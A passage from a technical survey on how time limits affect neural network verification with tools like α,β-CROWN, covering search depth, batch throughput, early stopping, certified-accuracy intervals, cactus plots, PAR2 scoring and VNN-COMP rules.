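How much the search contributes depends on how the benchmark's designers chose the instances. Kaulen and colleagues checked each run every 10 seconds. On a convolutional digit classifier, with every correctly classified image among the first 1,000 included, α,β-CROWN settled 918 of 929 instances, all but one within 10 seconds. For a vision transformer and two large residual networks, the designers excluded such easy cases and kept only instances that neither an attack nor a bound without splitting could settle. Only the search could settle these, and α,β-CROWN settled 251 of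 500 on the transformer. The 99% and 50% rates therefore measure largely different parts of the same program.

### Subproblems per second

Let $T$ be the time limit, $s$ the time spent before the search, $B$ the number of subproblems in a batch and $\tau$ the time per batch. The search then processes about

$$N = \frac{B\,(T - s)}{\tau}$$

subproblems. With $s = 5$ seconds, a 10-second limit loses half its time to overhead, and a 2,000-second limit loses a quarter of one percent.

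Larger batches help as long as the GPU has idle capacity, because $\tau$ then rises more slowly than $B$. Once the GPU is fully busy, doubling the batch size doubles the time per batch, so throughput does not improve. Memory often limits the batch size before that point. Every subproblem in a batch needs its own slopes, multipliers and neuron ranges, and during the search the slopes take up more memory than the weights. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split a network's weights across two GPUs, which cut peak memory by 34 to 39% on wide networks, but their method does not split the slopes.

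Suitable batch sizes vary widely. Liao and colleagues used batches of 1,024 for a network with 500 ReLUs and 512 for one with 16,634. For networks that approximate power-flow calculations in electricity grids, the settings file posted by zhouxingshi in *GenBaB / ml4acopf /config.yaml* specifies batches of only 64. It also specifies 50 gradient steps per batch, compared with 10 in the ACAS Xu settings, and each step needs another bounding pass. Li and colleagues describe control problems in which the GPU processes tens of thousands of small boxes at once.

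A search also needs time to fill its batches. If each round splits every open subproblem once, the search has one subproblem in the first round, two in the second and four in the third. The first ten rounds together handle 1,023 subproblems, one less than a single batch of 1,024. A proof that needs only a few dozen subproblems therefore leaves most of the GPU idle.

These settings can produce large differences in speed unrelated to the method under test. In early runs, Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured a 27-fold advantage for their two-GPU version, but later found it was spurious. The single-GPU version was enlarging its batches automatically and the two-GPU version was not, so the two had processed different workloads. Vorobyov and Ilyushin added an option that makes both versions use the same fixed batch size.

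Developers can also reduce the work in each pass. In *Dynamic Back-Substitution in Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, Kouvaros, Brückner and colleagues check at every step of the backward pass whether more neurons have become stable, which lets them simplify the coefficient matrix without loosening the bound. A verifier with this improvement explores the same tree faster.

### Why more time buys so little depth

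At a steady rate, the number of subproblems grows in proportion to time. The size of a full binary tree, however, roughly doubles with each level. If the limit rises from $T_1$ to $T_2$, the extra depth is about

$$\log_2 \frac{T_2 - s}{T_1 - s}.$$

Without overhead, raising the time limit from 10 to 2,000 seconds lets the search go $\log_2 200 \approx 7.6$ levels deeper. With 5 seconds of overhead, the gain is 8.6 levels, because the shorter run has only 5 seconds left for searching.

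Suppose a verifier handles 10,000 subproblems per second. In 10 seconds it can complete a full tree of depth 15, and in 2,000 seconds one of depth 23. A full tree of depth 40 has about $2.2 \times 10^{12}$ nodes and would take seven years. Using a GPU that is twice as fast adds one more level, as does doubling the time limit.

Real search trees are rarely full, because the verifier closes many subproblems early. If an average of $b$ out of every two children stay open, the number of open subproblems grows with depth $d$ like $b^d$, and multiplying the time by 200 lets the search go $\ln 200 / \ln b$ levels deeper, which is 13 levels for $b = 1.5$ and 56 for $b = 1.1$. So more time can help considerably when most splits close one side, but hardly at all when both sides usually stay open. Tighter bounds help by lowering $b$. If they let the verifier stop one level earlier on every path of a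 full tree, they save as much time as doubling the speed.

The steady rate is an approximation. Kaulen and colleagues found that later batches took much longer than earlier ones in Oval, another GPU-based verifier, but they did not see this in α,β-CROWN.

### Seven networks at three time limits

Liao and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN with limits of 10, 30 and 2,000 seconds on the first 100 test images for each of seven networks. Five are fully connected classifiers for MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, and the other two classify CIFAR-10 photographs. The label "5×100" means five hidden layers of 100 neurons each. The upper bound in the table is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and that an attack failed to break.

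| Network | ReLUs | Upper bound | Verified, 10 s | Verified, 30 s | Verified, 2,000 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 5×100 | 500 | 90% | 33% | 35% | 40% |
| MNIST 5×200 | 1,000 | 96% | 46% | 49% | 50% |
| MNIST 8×100 | 800 | 86% | 23% | 28% | 28% |
| MNIST 8×200 | 1,600 | 91% | 35% | 36% | 37% |
| MNIST 6×500 | 3,000 | 94% | 41% | 43% | 44% |
| CIFAR CNN-B-Adv | 16,634 | 62% | 34% | 40% | 42% |
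| CIFAR ResNet | 107,496 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

On the first six networks together, α,β-CROWN verified 212 of 600 images with a limit of 10 seconds per image, 231 with 30 seconds and 241 with 2,000. The attack failed on 519 of the 600. The first 20 extra seconds brought 19 more proofs, and the next 1,970 brought 10. Tripling the time allows about 1.6 more levels of a full tree, and going from 30 to 2,000 seconds allows about 6.1 more, so the number of proofs gained per level also fell. Part of the early gain may come from overhead, which takes a larger share of the 10-second limit. But most of the remaining images must need far larger trees than the verifier can finish in 2,000 seconds.

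Nearly all the extra time went to images that stayed undecided. On 5×100, the average time per image rose from 6.9 seconds at the shortest limit to 1,026 at the longest. The 50 undecided images, at 2,000 seconds each, account for about 1,000 seconds of that average. (For 8×100, Liao and colleagues give the average as 930 seconds in one place and 1,163 in another. The second must be right, since 58 undecided images alone would bring the average to 1,160.)

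The number of ReLUs is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The ResNet has 215 times as many ReLUs as the 5×100 network, yet α,β-CROWN settled all its images in an average of 2 seconds each. The ResNet's developers had used a training method that makes networks easy to verify but much less accurate, and the ResNet classifies only 29% of the images correctly.

The time limit also affects how two verifiers compare. Liao and colleagues ran MN-BaB, which combines branch and bound with multi-neuron relaxations, on three of the hard networks. On CNN-B-Adv, it left 43% of images undecided after 30 seconds, against 22% for α,β-CROWN. After 2,000 seconds, MN-BaB left 24% undecided and α,β-CROWN 20%, so the gap shrank from 21 percentage points to 4. On 5×100, a gap of 5 points disappeared. Liao and colleagues suspect that 30 seconds is too short for MN-BaB on CNN-B-Adv, the larger network.

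The ranking of verifiers can also depend on the network. With 2,000 seconds on 5×100, nnenum left 44% of images undecided and α,β-CROWN left 50%. On CNN-B-Adv, nnenum left 40% undecided, twice α,β-CROWN's share. Raising nnenum's time limit to 10,000 seconds on 5×100 increased its share of verified images by only 3 points, to 49%.

### Many small MILPs instead of one large search

A verifier might do better to switch methods if more time for the same search brings so little. Liao and colleagues' tool, Hybrid MILP, runs α,β-CROWN for 10 seconds, or 30 on the two larger hard networks, then passes the undecided images to a second stage.

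That stage tightens the range of every neuron, layer by layer. For each neuron, it solves a partial MILP, in which only $K$ of the earlier ReLUs get a binary variable and the rest keep the triangle relaxation. The resulting range is valid, and the tighter ranges in one layer make the triangles smaller in the next layer's problems. With $N$ neurons, the worst case is about $N \cdot 2^K$ linear programs, whereas a search over all the neurons could need $2^N$. Neurons in the same layer do not depend on each other, so the tool solves their problems in parallel.

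A small $K$ can miss a proof. In the two-neuron network of the earlier sections, the triangle bound is $-0.5$. It stays at $-0.5$ with one binary variable and becomes exactly 0.5 with two. A large $K$, on the other hand, soon becomes expensive. Liao and colleagues varied $K$ for the third layer of the 5×100 network on one image:

| Binary variables | Time | Average width of the ranges |
|---|---|---|
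| 0 | 2.6 s | 1.76 |
| 10 | 22.5 s | 1.37 |
| 20 | 42 s | 1.15 |
| 25 | 140 s | 1.06 |
| 29 | 373 s | 1.00 |
| 116 (all) | 3,300 s | 0.90 |

The first 20 variables achieve about 70% of the possible narrowing in just over 1% of the time. Liao and colleagues chose 21 to 24 variables for this layer, 48 for the layer before it, and fewer for the deeper layers.

So much depends on choosing the right neurons. The tool first solves the LP in which every ReLU has its triangle, and looks at the solution. Take the case where it wants an upper limit on some target neuron, and let a ReLU in the layer just before have input $\hat{x}^*$ and output $x^*$ in that solution. If $w$ is the weight from the ReLU to the target, the score is

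$$w\,\big(x^* - \max(\hat{x}^*, 0)\big).$$

This score is the amount by which the relaxed output exceeds the true one, multiplied by its effect on the target. For earlier layers, the score is computed by propagating the error forward through the layers before the target. Counterexample-guided branching uses almost the same score but evaluates it at a point from bound propagation. Hybrid MILP has time to get its point from an LP because it solves only one per target neuron.

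Liao and colleagues prove that a ReLU's score is at least as large as the improvement from giving only that ReLU a binary variable, so a ReLU with score zero would bring no improvement on its own. On one CIFAR-10 image, 10 variables chosen by this score narrowed the ranges as much as 22 chosen by a score adapted from FSB.

The next table gives the share of images left undecided and the average time per image. Refined β-CROWN is α,β-CROWN with its optional MILP stage switched on.

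| Network | α,β-CROWN, 2,000 s limit | Refined β-CROWN | Hybrid MILP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 5×100 | 50%; 1,026 s | 13%; 92 s | 13%; 46 s |
| MNIST 5×200 | 46%; 930 s | 9%; 80 s | 8%; 71 s |
| MNIST 8×100 | 58%; 1,163 s | 21%; 102 s | 15%; 61 s |
| MNIST 8×200 | 54%; 1,083 s | 16%; 83 s | 8%; 78 s |
| MNIST 6×500 | 50%; 1,002 s | – | 10%; 402 s |
| CIFAR CNN-B-Adv | 20%; 373 s | – | 11%; 417 s |

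Hybrid MILP proved robustness for many images that α,β-CROWN had left undecided after more than half an hour. On the 5×100 network, it verified 77% of the images, while α,β-CROWN verified 40%. Most of the images on that network that α,β-CROWN could not verify and the attack could not break were therefore robust.

### How strong the comparison is

The first column understates what α,β-CROWN can do on the four smallest networks. Its developers recommend adding the MILP stage for networks of this kind. With that stage, it ties with Hybrid MILP on 5×100 and comes within a point of it on 5×200. The result dates back to the 2021 β-CROWN paper, from which Liao and colleagues quote a figure of 14.3% undecided for refined β-CROWN on 5×100.

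A later experiment also suggests that, on these networks, switching on α,β-CROWN's MILP stage matters far more than extending the time limit. Kaulen and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN with that stage on what appear to be the same 5×100 and 8×100 networks, at the same radius. Within 600 seconds it settled 868 of 960 correctly classified images (90%) on the first network and 767 of 947 (81%) on the second. If refuted images also count as settled in Liao and colleagues' data, α,β-CROWN without the stage settled 49% and 40% in 2,000 seconds, and Hybrid MILP 87% and 85%. Kaulen and colleagues used 1,000 images instead of 100 and a faster GPU, so differences of a few points mean little, but neither change is likely to explain a rise from 49% to 90% in less than a third of the time.

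Hybrid MILP still has a clear advantage elsewhere. It was faster than refined β-CROWN on all four small networks and left half as many images undecided on 8×200. Liao and colleagues report that refined β-CROWN does not scale to 6×500 and CNN-B-Adv, so plain α,β-CROWN is the fairer baseline there, and Hybrid MILP left far fewer images undecided than α,β-CROWN. However, Hybrid MILP used more hardware, running 20 CPU threads after the GPU stage, and its developers chose the number of binary variables by experiment.

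Liao and colleagues could not run GCP-CROWN, the version of α,β-CROWN with general cutting planes, because they had no licence for the MILP solver it needs. They instead quote its published result on CNN-B-Adv, where it verified 48.5% against an upper bound of 65%, leaving 16.5% undecided. Plain β-CROWN left 18.5% undecided in the same test. They infer that Hybrid MILP, which left 11% undecided, would beat both. This is plausible, but the images were different and somewhat easier. They also did not test BICCOS. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) reports that BICCOS handles large networks that earlier cutting-plane methods could not.

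Liao and colleagues also chose the six networks for their difficulty, because α,β-CROWN already handles easy instances well. None of the networks had been trained to be easy to verify. The researchers argue that such networks matter because users cannot always retrain a network to suit the verifier, and that recent competitions have concentrated on instances solvable within tens of seconds. Their experiments show that branch and bound can stall on a network with only 500 ReLUs. Because the networks were selected for difficulty, the experiments do not show how often this happens on the networks people want to verify.

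### Stopping hopeless runs early

Hybrid MILP abandons the search after a fixed 10 or 30 seconds. Kaulen and colleagues instead try to predict, during a run, whether it will finish within the limit. Stopping the runs that won't finish could save a lot of computing time. In their experiment, α,β-CROWN had 600 seconds for each of 7,519 instances from 11 benchmarks, and it settled 5,785. The whole experiment took about 326 GPU-hours, of which the 1,734 unsettled runs account for 289 if each used its full 10 minutes.

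Every 10 seconds, their method collects a set of measurements, or features, from the verifier. Some stay fixed throughout the run:

- the network's margin on the original image
- the margin at the worst input that the attack found
- the bounds from before the search
- the number of unstable neurons

Other features describe the search so far, including the number of subproblems created and finished, the fraction proved, the depth of the tree, the current lowest bound and the time taken by the latest GPU batch. A random forest combines the votes of 200 decision trees on all the features into a confidence that the run will time out. If the confidence exceeds a threshold $\theta$, the method stops the run and reports the instance as undecided. Each 10-second checkpoint has its own forest, because the same amount of progress implies a different chance of timing out after 20 seconds than after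 500.

An early stop can lose a result but cannot create a false proof. The threshold controls how many results the user is willing to lose. These are the totals for α,β-CROWN over all 11 benchmarks, added up from Kaulen and colleagues' figures:

| Threshold | GPU-hours | Settled instances lost |
|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | 326 | – |
| $\theta = 0.99$ | 71 | 17 |
| $\theta = 0.9$ | 49 | 41 |
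| $\theta = 0.5$ | 35 | 160 |

At the strictest threshold, the method cut running time by 78% and lost 0.3% of the settled instances. Ten of the 17 losses came from the same digit classifier, on which α,β-CROWN had left only one instance unsettled, so the forests had almost no timeouts to learn from. Kaulen and colleagues report an average saving of 64% across the benchmarks and the three verifiers they tested.

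How much time early stopping saves depends on how the running times are distributed. On one small CIFAR-10 network, α,β-CROWN settled nearly every solvable instance within seconds, and early stopping cut the total time from 51.7 hours to 2.5 while losing one result. On 5×100 it saved only 30%, because runs that finished took up about half the time. The MILP stage also delays many of those results, which makes it harder to tell a slow run from one that will time out.

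For α,β-CROWN, the most useful features were the number of subproblems and the current lowest bound. The number of unstable neurons, which limits how deep the tree can get, contributed little. Kaulen and colleagues suggest this is because 600 seconds is never enough to explore the whole tree, which agrees with the argument about depth above.

They calculated these savings by replaying completed runs. To train the forests, they first had to run the verifier to the full limit on 80% of each benchmark's instances. Someone who wants to check 1,000 images once would save little, since most of them would have to serve as training data. The method is worthwhile when a user verifies many more instances of the same kind with the same verifier and limit. A different limit needs new forests, because an instance that the verifier can't solve in 600 seconds may be solvable in 2,000.

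Kaulen and colleagues also tried to predict a run's running time from its state after 10 seconds. This worked well on 5×100 and 8×100 but poorly on several other benchmarks. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, concludes that one can reliably predict whether a run will time out at a given limit, but not its exact running time. A user can therefore learn early that a run will probably time out at the current limit, but not what limit would be enough.

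## How undecided instances change reported rates and rankings

Papers that report a verification rate usually fix one time limit and count every undecided instance as unproved. A longer limit might prove some of those instances and would not undo existing proofs, so the rate is a lower bound on the share of instances whose property is true. The gap between the rate and the true share depends on how many undecided instances have a true property, which the rate alone does not show.

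### The interval for robust accuracy

For image classifiers the usual figure is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust within the limit. Suppose a test set has $n$ images and the network classifies $c$ of them correctly. The verifier proves $p$ of these robust, refutes $r$ and leaves $u$ undecided, so $p + r + u = c$. (Misclassified images need no search, because the unchanged image is already a counterexample.) The network's robust accuracy, the share of images that it classifies correctly throughout the allowed box, then satisfies

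$$\frac{p}{n} \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p + u}{n}.$$

The lower end is the certified accuracy, which equals the true robust accuracy only if no undecided image is robust. With more time, each new proof raises the lower end and each new counterexample lowers the upper end, in both cases by $1/n$. Two papers can therefore correctly report different certified accuracies for the same network.

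In the VNN-COMP 2026 report, Ladner and colleagues list the results of running α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers, for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network. CNN-7 is a convolutional network, and its wide version has twice as many filters per layer. A radius of 2/255 lets every colour value change by up to 2 on a scale from 0 to 255. The last two columns are calculated from the others, and all figures are percentages of the test set.

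| Network | Correct | Proved | Undecided | Refuted | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, CNN-7 | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 | 10.92 | 66.04–72.62 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wide | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 | 10.76 | 60.28–74.61 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, CNN-7 | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 | 20.36 | 35.49–36.83 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, wide | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 | 21.82 | 34.60–35.92 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255, CNN-7 | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 | 11.04 | 27.81–30.17 |
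| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255, wide | 41.89 | 28.35 | 4.01 | 9.53 | 28.35–32.36 |

In total, 2,994 of the 60,000 runs timed out. At 1,000 seconds each, they took about 832 hours.

CNN-7's certified accuracy at 2/255 is almost six points higher than the wide network's, but only because α,β-CROWN timed out on more than twice as many of the wide network's images. It refuted nearly the same share of images on both networks, and the wide network classifies more unperturbed images correctly. The intervals for the two networks' robust accuracy overlap, so results with a 1,000-second limit don't show which network is more robust.

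Some assumption about the undecided images is needed to go further. If the same fraction $q$ of them is robust on both networks, the wide one is more robust when

$$60.28 + 14.33q > 66.04 + 6.58q,$$

which means $q > 0.74$. Among the correctly classified images that α,β-CROWN did settle, about 85% were robust on each network. Applying those shares to the undecided images would put the wide network slightly ahead, at 72.4% against 71.7%.

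That extrapolation is unsafe because the images left undecided at a time limit are not a random sample. In 2020 experiments on small digit classifiers, Bunel and colleagues varied the margin by which properties were true or false. Properties with a large margin were easy to decide, while those close to the border took much longer. The undecided images are therefore likely to be close to the border, and robust images may be more or less common among them than among the rest. On one small digit classifier, Liao and colleagues' Hybrid MILP proved most of the images that α,β-CROWN had left undecided to be robust, but this need not hold for other networks.

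The intervals for the other two pairs also overlap, but the time limit leaves less doubt about which network is more robust. At 8/255, the wide network could be more robust only if over two thirds of its undecided images were robust and the fraction for CNN-7 were much lower. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the wide network leads unless a much larger fraction of CNN-7's undecided images is robust. The intervals cover only the uncertainty from undecided images, but chance in training also matters for gaps this small. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) reports standard deviations of up to 0.5 points for similar networks trained from three random starting points, about the size of the Tiny ImageNet gap of 0.54.

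For instances that stay undecided, Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, offer a probabilistic answer, which is weaker than a proof. They estimate the range of each hidden neuron from random inputs in the box instead of computing a sound bound. The estimated ranges are narrower, so the relaxation is tighter and the final bound is higher. They use a classical sampling result to choose how many inputs to draw so that, with a chosen probability, at most a chosen fraction of further random inputs would produce values outside the range. They also bound how far outside the range those values could fall, and they report answers with at least 99% confidence on competition instances that formal verifiers could not settle. A few adversarial images could still lie in the small fraction that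 the estimate ignores. Such answers are informative about an undecided image, but adding them to the certified accuracy would turn a proved lower bound into an estimate.

### Comparing networks trained for certification

Certified accuracy matters most in research on certified training, which aims to produce networks that a verifier can prove robust. IBP, the simplest of the current methods, uses interval arithmetic to bound the network's output during training and minimizes the worst-case loss under those bounds. CROWN-IBP uses CROWN's tighter bounds for the output. SABR applies interval arithmetic to a smaller box around an adversarial input, and MTL-IBP trains on a weighted average of the interval loss and the loss on an adversarial input. Researchers usually compare these methods by certified accuracy and by clean accuracy, the share of unmodified images classified correctly.

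A gain in certified accuracy from one paper to the next may come from better training, a better verifier or a longer time limit. Earlier papers used the verifiers Oval and MN-BaB, for example, while Kaulen and colleagues used α,β-CROWN. *CTBench*, a benchmark from 2025, lists differences in certification among the reasons published results are hard to compare. It found that the claimed advantage of recent methods shrank significantly with a fair training schedule, fair certification and proper tuning for the older methods.

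The choice of verifier can reverse a ranking. In the extreme case, the verifier does no search, and only the images that CROWN proves robust with a single bound count. Kaulen and colleagues checked CIFAR-10 networks this way after retraining them at 2/255 with published settings. The IBP network reached 53.2% and the MTL-IBP network 50.1%. But the IBP network's robust accuracy could be at most 57.5%, its accuracy under a PGD attack. MTL-IBP had produced the more robust network, but proving this required search. The original MTL-IBP network, which its developers had certified at 51.35% without a complete verifier, reached 63.24% with one.

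The same effect appears within a single method. Ranking ten MTL-IBP networks by certified accuracy, first with CROWN alone and then with complete verification, produced two orders with a rank correlation of only 0.33, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. At a radius of 8/255, the correlation was 0.98, and complete verification added little to what CROWN had already proved.

The results for time limits between no search and 1,000 seconds are more reassuring. Kaulen and colleagues mainly argue that one pair of accuracies is a poor summary of a training method, because each method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. They tuned four methods automatically, with 300 trials per method on each benchmark, and compared the Pareto fronts. A network is on the Pareto front if no other network is at least as good on both measures and better on one. They then checked how the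 fronts would have looked with shorter time limits.

On CIFAR-10, a 100-second limit was enough to recover most of the networks on the fronts. Certified accuracies were lower, but the comparison between methods hardly changed. At 2/255, total verification time fell from 1,311 to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 hours for SABR. The researchers describe the saving as more than tenfold, but these figures give six- to sevenfold. Tiny ImageNet needed a 250-second limit, which roughly halved verification time. The researchers conclude that long limits are needed to report the highest certified accuracies, but much shorter ones are enough to distinguish between training methods. They would like the field to aim for networks that are quick to verify instead of using ever longer limits to verify a few more images.

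These tests used only CNN-7 networks, so they support a short limit for comparing networks of the same size but do not show that it is fair between architectures. Kaulen and colleagues used a 300-second limit for a preliminary comparison of five architectures, and they warn that this may favour the smaller ones. A wider network takes longer per bound and fills the GPU's memory sooner. The study's hardware could process 1,024 subproblems of CNN-7 at once but only 512 of the wide version. In that comparison, the standard CNN-7 made up more than half of SABR's Pareto front, mainly at the end with high certified accuracy. The standard network may be better there, but a limit too short for the wide network would give the same result.

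### The limits that papers use

A time limit of 1,000 seconds is close to a convention in certified training. Kaulen and colleagues, *CTBench* and the paper that introduced MTL-IBP all used it on their main benchmarks. Elsewhere the limits vary widely, even within a single paper.

| Work | Limit per instance |
|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | 10, 30 and 2,000 s for α,β-CROWN |
| Ladner and colleagues | 20 s for sentence classifiers, 100 s for CIFAR-100, 480 s for traffic signs |
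| Zhou and colleagues | 100 s for CIFAR-100, three days for a quadrotor |
| Wang and colleagues | 3 minutes or 1 hour |
| Davis and colleagues | 200–450 s for α,β-CROWN, 30 minutes for Marabou |
| Kaulen, König and Hoos | 600 s |
| Ren and colleagues | 1,000 s |
| Kaulen and colleagues | 1,000 s, or 300 s for MNIST and for other architectures |
| Bunel and colleagues | 1 or 2 hours in the main experiments |

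Even under equal time limits, a verifier can do more computation on faster hardware. Kaulen and colleagues ran each experiment on one Nvidia H100 GPU. In the competition, every team that wanted a GPU chose a machine with the much slower A10G. A verifier gets through more subproblems in a hundred seconds on the H100, so it could show a higher rate there on the same network.

Time limits also affect studies that use a verifier as a tool and never report a verification rate. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, look for circuits, small parts of a network that reproduce its behaviour on some task. Their basic algorithm starts with the whole network and tries to remove one component at a time. Before each removal, α,β-CROWN has to prove that the remaining circuit's output stays close to the full network's for every input in a region. If the verifier times out,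 the component has to stay for the guarantee to hold. With a 45-second limit, for example, the circuit would keep a component that the verifier could have proved unnecessary if given a minute.

A short time limit can thus make a circuit larger than it needs to be. On CIFAR-10, the circuits that Hadad and colleagues found with proofs had 19.2 filters on average, against 16.5 for circuits found by testing sample inputs. The larger circuits are more reliable, since only 46.5% of the sampled ones were robust over the whole region. But some of the extra filters may be necessary while others remain only because a query timed out, and the average size doesn't show how many are of each kind. Timeouts also weaken claims that a circuit is minimal. One of the paper's definitions requires that removing any single component would break the agreement with the full network, and an undecided query does not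 establish that. In their main text, the researchers report the total time per circuit, about 50 minutes on CIFAR-10, but not the limit on each query.

### Cactus plots and crossing curves

Researchers can avoid depending on one time limit by reporting results for all limits up to the longest they tried. The usual figure is a cactus plot, which sorts each verifier's solved instances from fastest to slowest and plots the time of the $k$-th instance at position $k$. The number of a verifier's points below height $T$ is the number of instances it solves with a limit of $T$. Some papers swap the axes or plot the share of instances solved instead of the number.

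One long run per instance is enough to draw the whole curve if the verifier behaves the same way under every time limit. Some verifiers don't, such as one that spends a fixed fraction of its limit on a preparatory stage, so that its search would start earlier under a shorter limit. A curve drawn from one long run would understate that verifier's performance at short limits.

The plot can be used to compare the share of properties that verifiers solve, or the time they take to reach a given share. On 188 properties of the ACAS Xu networks, Bunel and colleagues found that Reluplex solved 79.3% within two hours, while their best method, which splits inputs with the BaBSB rule, solved 98.4% within one hour. BaBSB reached 79.3% about a hundred times faster than Reluplex did. Comparing times can be more informative when both verifiers solve nearly all of a benchmark, because the shares they solve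 must then be close.

If one verifier's curve is better at every time limit, the ranking does not depend on which limit the paper reports. But the curves often cross, and one common reason is that verifiers divide their time differently between bounding and splitting. In the ACAS Xu experiments, BaBSB averaged 1.81 seconds per node of the search tree and Planet averaged 0.0015 seconds. At those rates, a ten-second limit would allow BaBSB five nodes and Planet more than six thousand. Tight bounds help only if the limit leaves time to compute enough of them, while fast, loose bounds help most on instances that need little search.

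On the smaller of the two digit-classification networks that Bunel and colleagues tested, the curves of BaBSR and the MILP solver cross, and the solver narrowly won on the hardest properties. With a limit of a few minutes instead of an hour, the paper would have shown only BaBSR's lead. The choice of methods to compare also depended on a short limit. To save time, the researchers dropped every method that did much worse than the MILP solver on properties the solver could settle within 100 seconds. Any method that starts slowly but does well on hard properties would have failed this test.

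The time limit changed the ranking more sharply in an experiment with PEREGRiNN, a verifier that uses convex optimization to decide which neuron to fix next. Its developers compared it with four others on 300 robustness properties of three digit classifiers, running each verifier on a single processor core. With a limit of 300 seconds, PEREGRiNN settled 206 properties, nnenum 172, Venus 159, Neurify 149 and Marabou 125. With a very short limit, Neurify would have ranked first by a wide margin instead of fourth. nnenum also led PEREGRiNN until each had settled about 150 properties. PEREGRiNN then kept settling more, while Neurify settled no more within the limit.

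Marabou came last at every time limit, but the limit affected how far behind it was. On the smallest network with the smaller radius, Marabou took about 40 seconds or more per property, even where Neurify found a counterexample in a hundredth of a second. Under a 30-second limit, Marabou would have solved none of these properties, although it settled most of them when it had more time.

The curves for two versions of the same tool can also cross. PEREGRiNN's developers tested several objectives for its optimization step, and their preferred one overtook two simpler alternatives only at time limits longer than about 1.2 seconds.

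### What timeouts do to average times

Papers often print an average running time beside the rate, and undecided instances distort that figure too. Suppose verifier A solves 80 instances at 10 seconds each. Verifier B solves the same 80 at 5 seconds each and another 10 at 200 seconds each. B is twice as fast wherever both succeed, and it solves more. Yet its mean over solved instances is

$$\frac{80 \times 5 + 10 \times 200}{90} \approx 26.7 \text{ seconds},$$

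while A's is 10. The mean penalizes B for solving the hard instances. Averaging only over instances that both verifiers solve gives 5 seconds against 10, which is a fair comparison of speed on the easy instances but gives B no credit for the other ten.

Another option is to include the timeouts and count each as the limit itself. Let $F(t)$ be the share of instances solved within $t$ seconds. The average with a limit of $T$ is then

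$$M(T) = \int_0^T \big(1 - F(t)\big)\,dt,$$

because at each moment only the unsolved instances are still using time. This average grows with the limit as long as any instance remains unsolved. The ten MTL-IBP networks that Kaulen and colleagues verified at 2/255 required about 100,000 runs. Their totals of 1,311 and 208 hours come to 47 seconds per run with a limit of 1,000 seconds and 7.5 seconds with a limit of 100. The networks and the verifier were the same in both cases.

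The formula also gives an estimate of how many runs were undecided. Between 100 and 1,000 seconds, the average grew by about 40 seconds, so on average about 4.4% of the runs (40/900) were still going during that span. Since the undecided share can only fall with time, it was at least 4.4% at 100 seconds and at most 4.4% at 1,000. The extra 1,100 hours were therefore spent on a small minority of the images.

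Counting a timeout as exactly $T$ treats an unsolved instance like one that the verifier solved at the last moment. Comparisons of logic solvers commonly use a harsher rule called PAR2, the penalized average runtime with factor 2, which counts each unsolved instance as twice the limit. For $n$ instances, of which $u$ remain undecided,

$$\text{PAR2}(T) = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\sum_{\text{solved}} t_i + 2T u\Big) = M(T) + T\big(1 - F(T)\big).$$

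A lower score is better. PAR2 combines speed and coverage in one number, and it correctly ranks B above A in the example. But the penalty is a multiple of the time limit, so the limit still affects the result. The example can be extended with a verifier C, which solves 70 of the benchmark's 100 instances in 1 second each and another 15 in 150 seconds each.

| Verifier | Solved, 100 s | PAR2, 100 s | Solved, 300 s | PAR2, 300 s |
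|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 48.0 | 80 | 128.0 |
| B | 80 | 44.0 | 90 | 84.0 |
| C | 70 | 60.7 | 85 | 113.2 |

A scores better than C with a limit of 100 seconds but worse with a limit of 300. A's score rises from 48 to 128, although it solves the same instances in the same time. If the limit grew further and no verifier solved anything new, the penalties would far exceed the measured times, and PAR2 would rank the verifiers almost purely by how many instances they leave unsolved. An instance's contribution to the sum also jumps at the limit. With $T = 300$, an instance that takes 299 seconds adds 299, and one that would have taken 301 adds 600.

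## How the annual competition sets limits and scores

Verification rates from different papers are hard to compare because the instances, machines and time limits differ. The annual competition, VNN-COMP, removes most of these differences. Anyone may propose a benchmark, developers submit their tools, and the organizers run the tools on the same instances. Zhou and colleagues list α,β-CROWN as the winner of every competition from 2021 to 2025, and it won again in 2026. The ranking still depends on the time limits and the rules for scoring answers.

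### Six hours per benchmark

Whoever proposes a benchmark also sets its time limits. In the 2026 rules, which Ladner and colleagues describe, each instance may have its own limit, but the limits within a benchmark may add up to at most six hours, or 21,600 seconds. If all $n$ instances have the same limit, it can be at most

$$T = \frac{21{,}600}{n} \text{ seconds.}$$

A benchmark with six instances can allow an hour for each, and one with 100 instances can allow 216 seconds. The safeNLP benchmark, which checks small sentence classifiers, has 1,080 instances and so allows 20 seconds for each.

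The number of instances therefore often determines the limit, regardless of how long the problems take to solve. Early runs on the ACAS Xu networks took anywhere from seconds to days, but the competition includes 186 ACAS Xu instances, so each gets 116 seconds. A traffic-sign benchmark has 45 instances, so its designers chose a limit of 480 seconds. For tllverifybench, a set of networks with a special lattice structure, a script instead uses the chosen limit to decide how many networks to include.

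A longer time limit per instance allows fewer instances. The 1,000-second limit common in certified training would allow only 21, so solving one more or one fewer would change a tool's result by almost five percentage points.

The next table groups the 24 benchmarks of the 2026 regular track, the main part of the competition, by average time limit, which is a benchmark's total time divided by its number of instances. Some averages are approximate because the published totals are rounded to a tenth of an hour.

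| Average limit | Benchmarks, with average limit in seconds | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| 20–30 s | safeNLP 20, lsnc 27, cora 30 | 1,340 |
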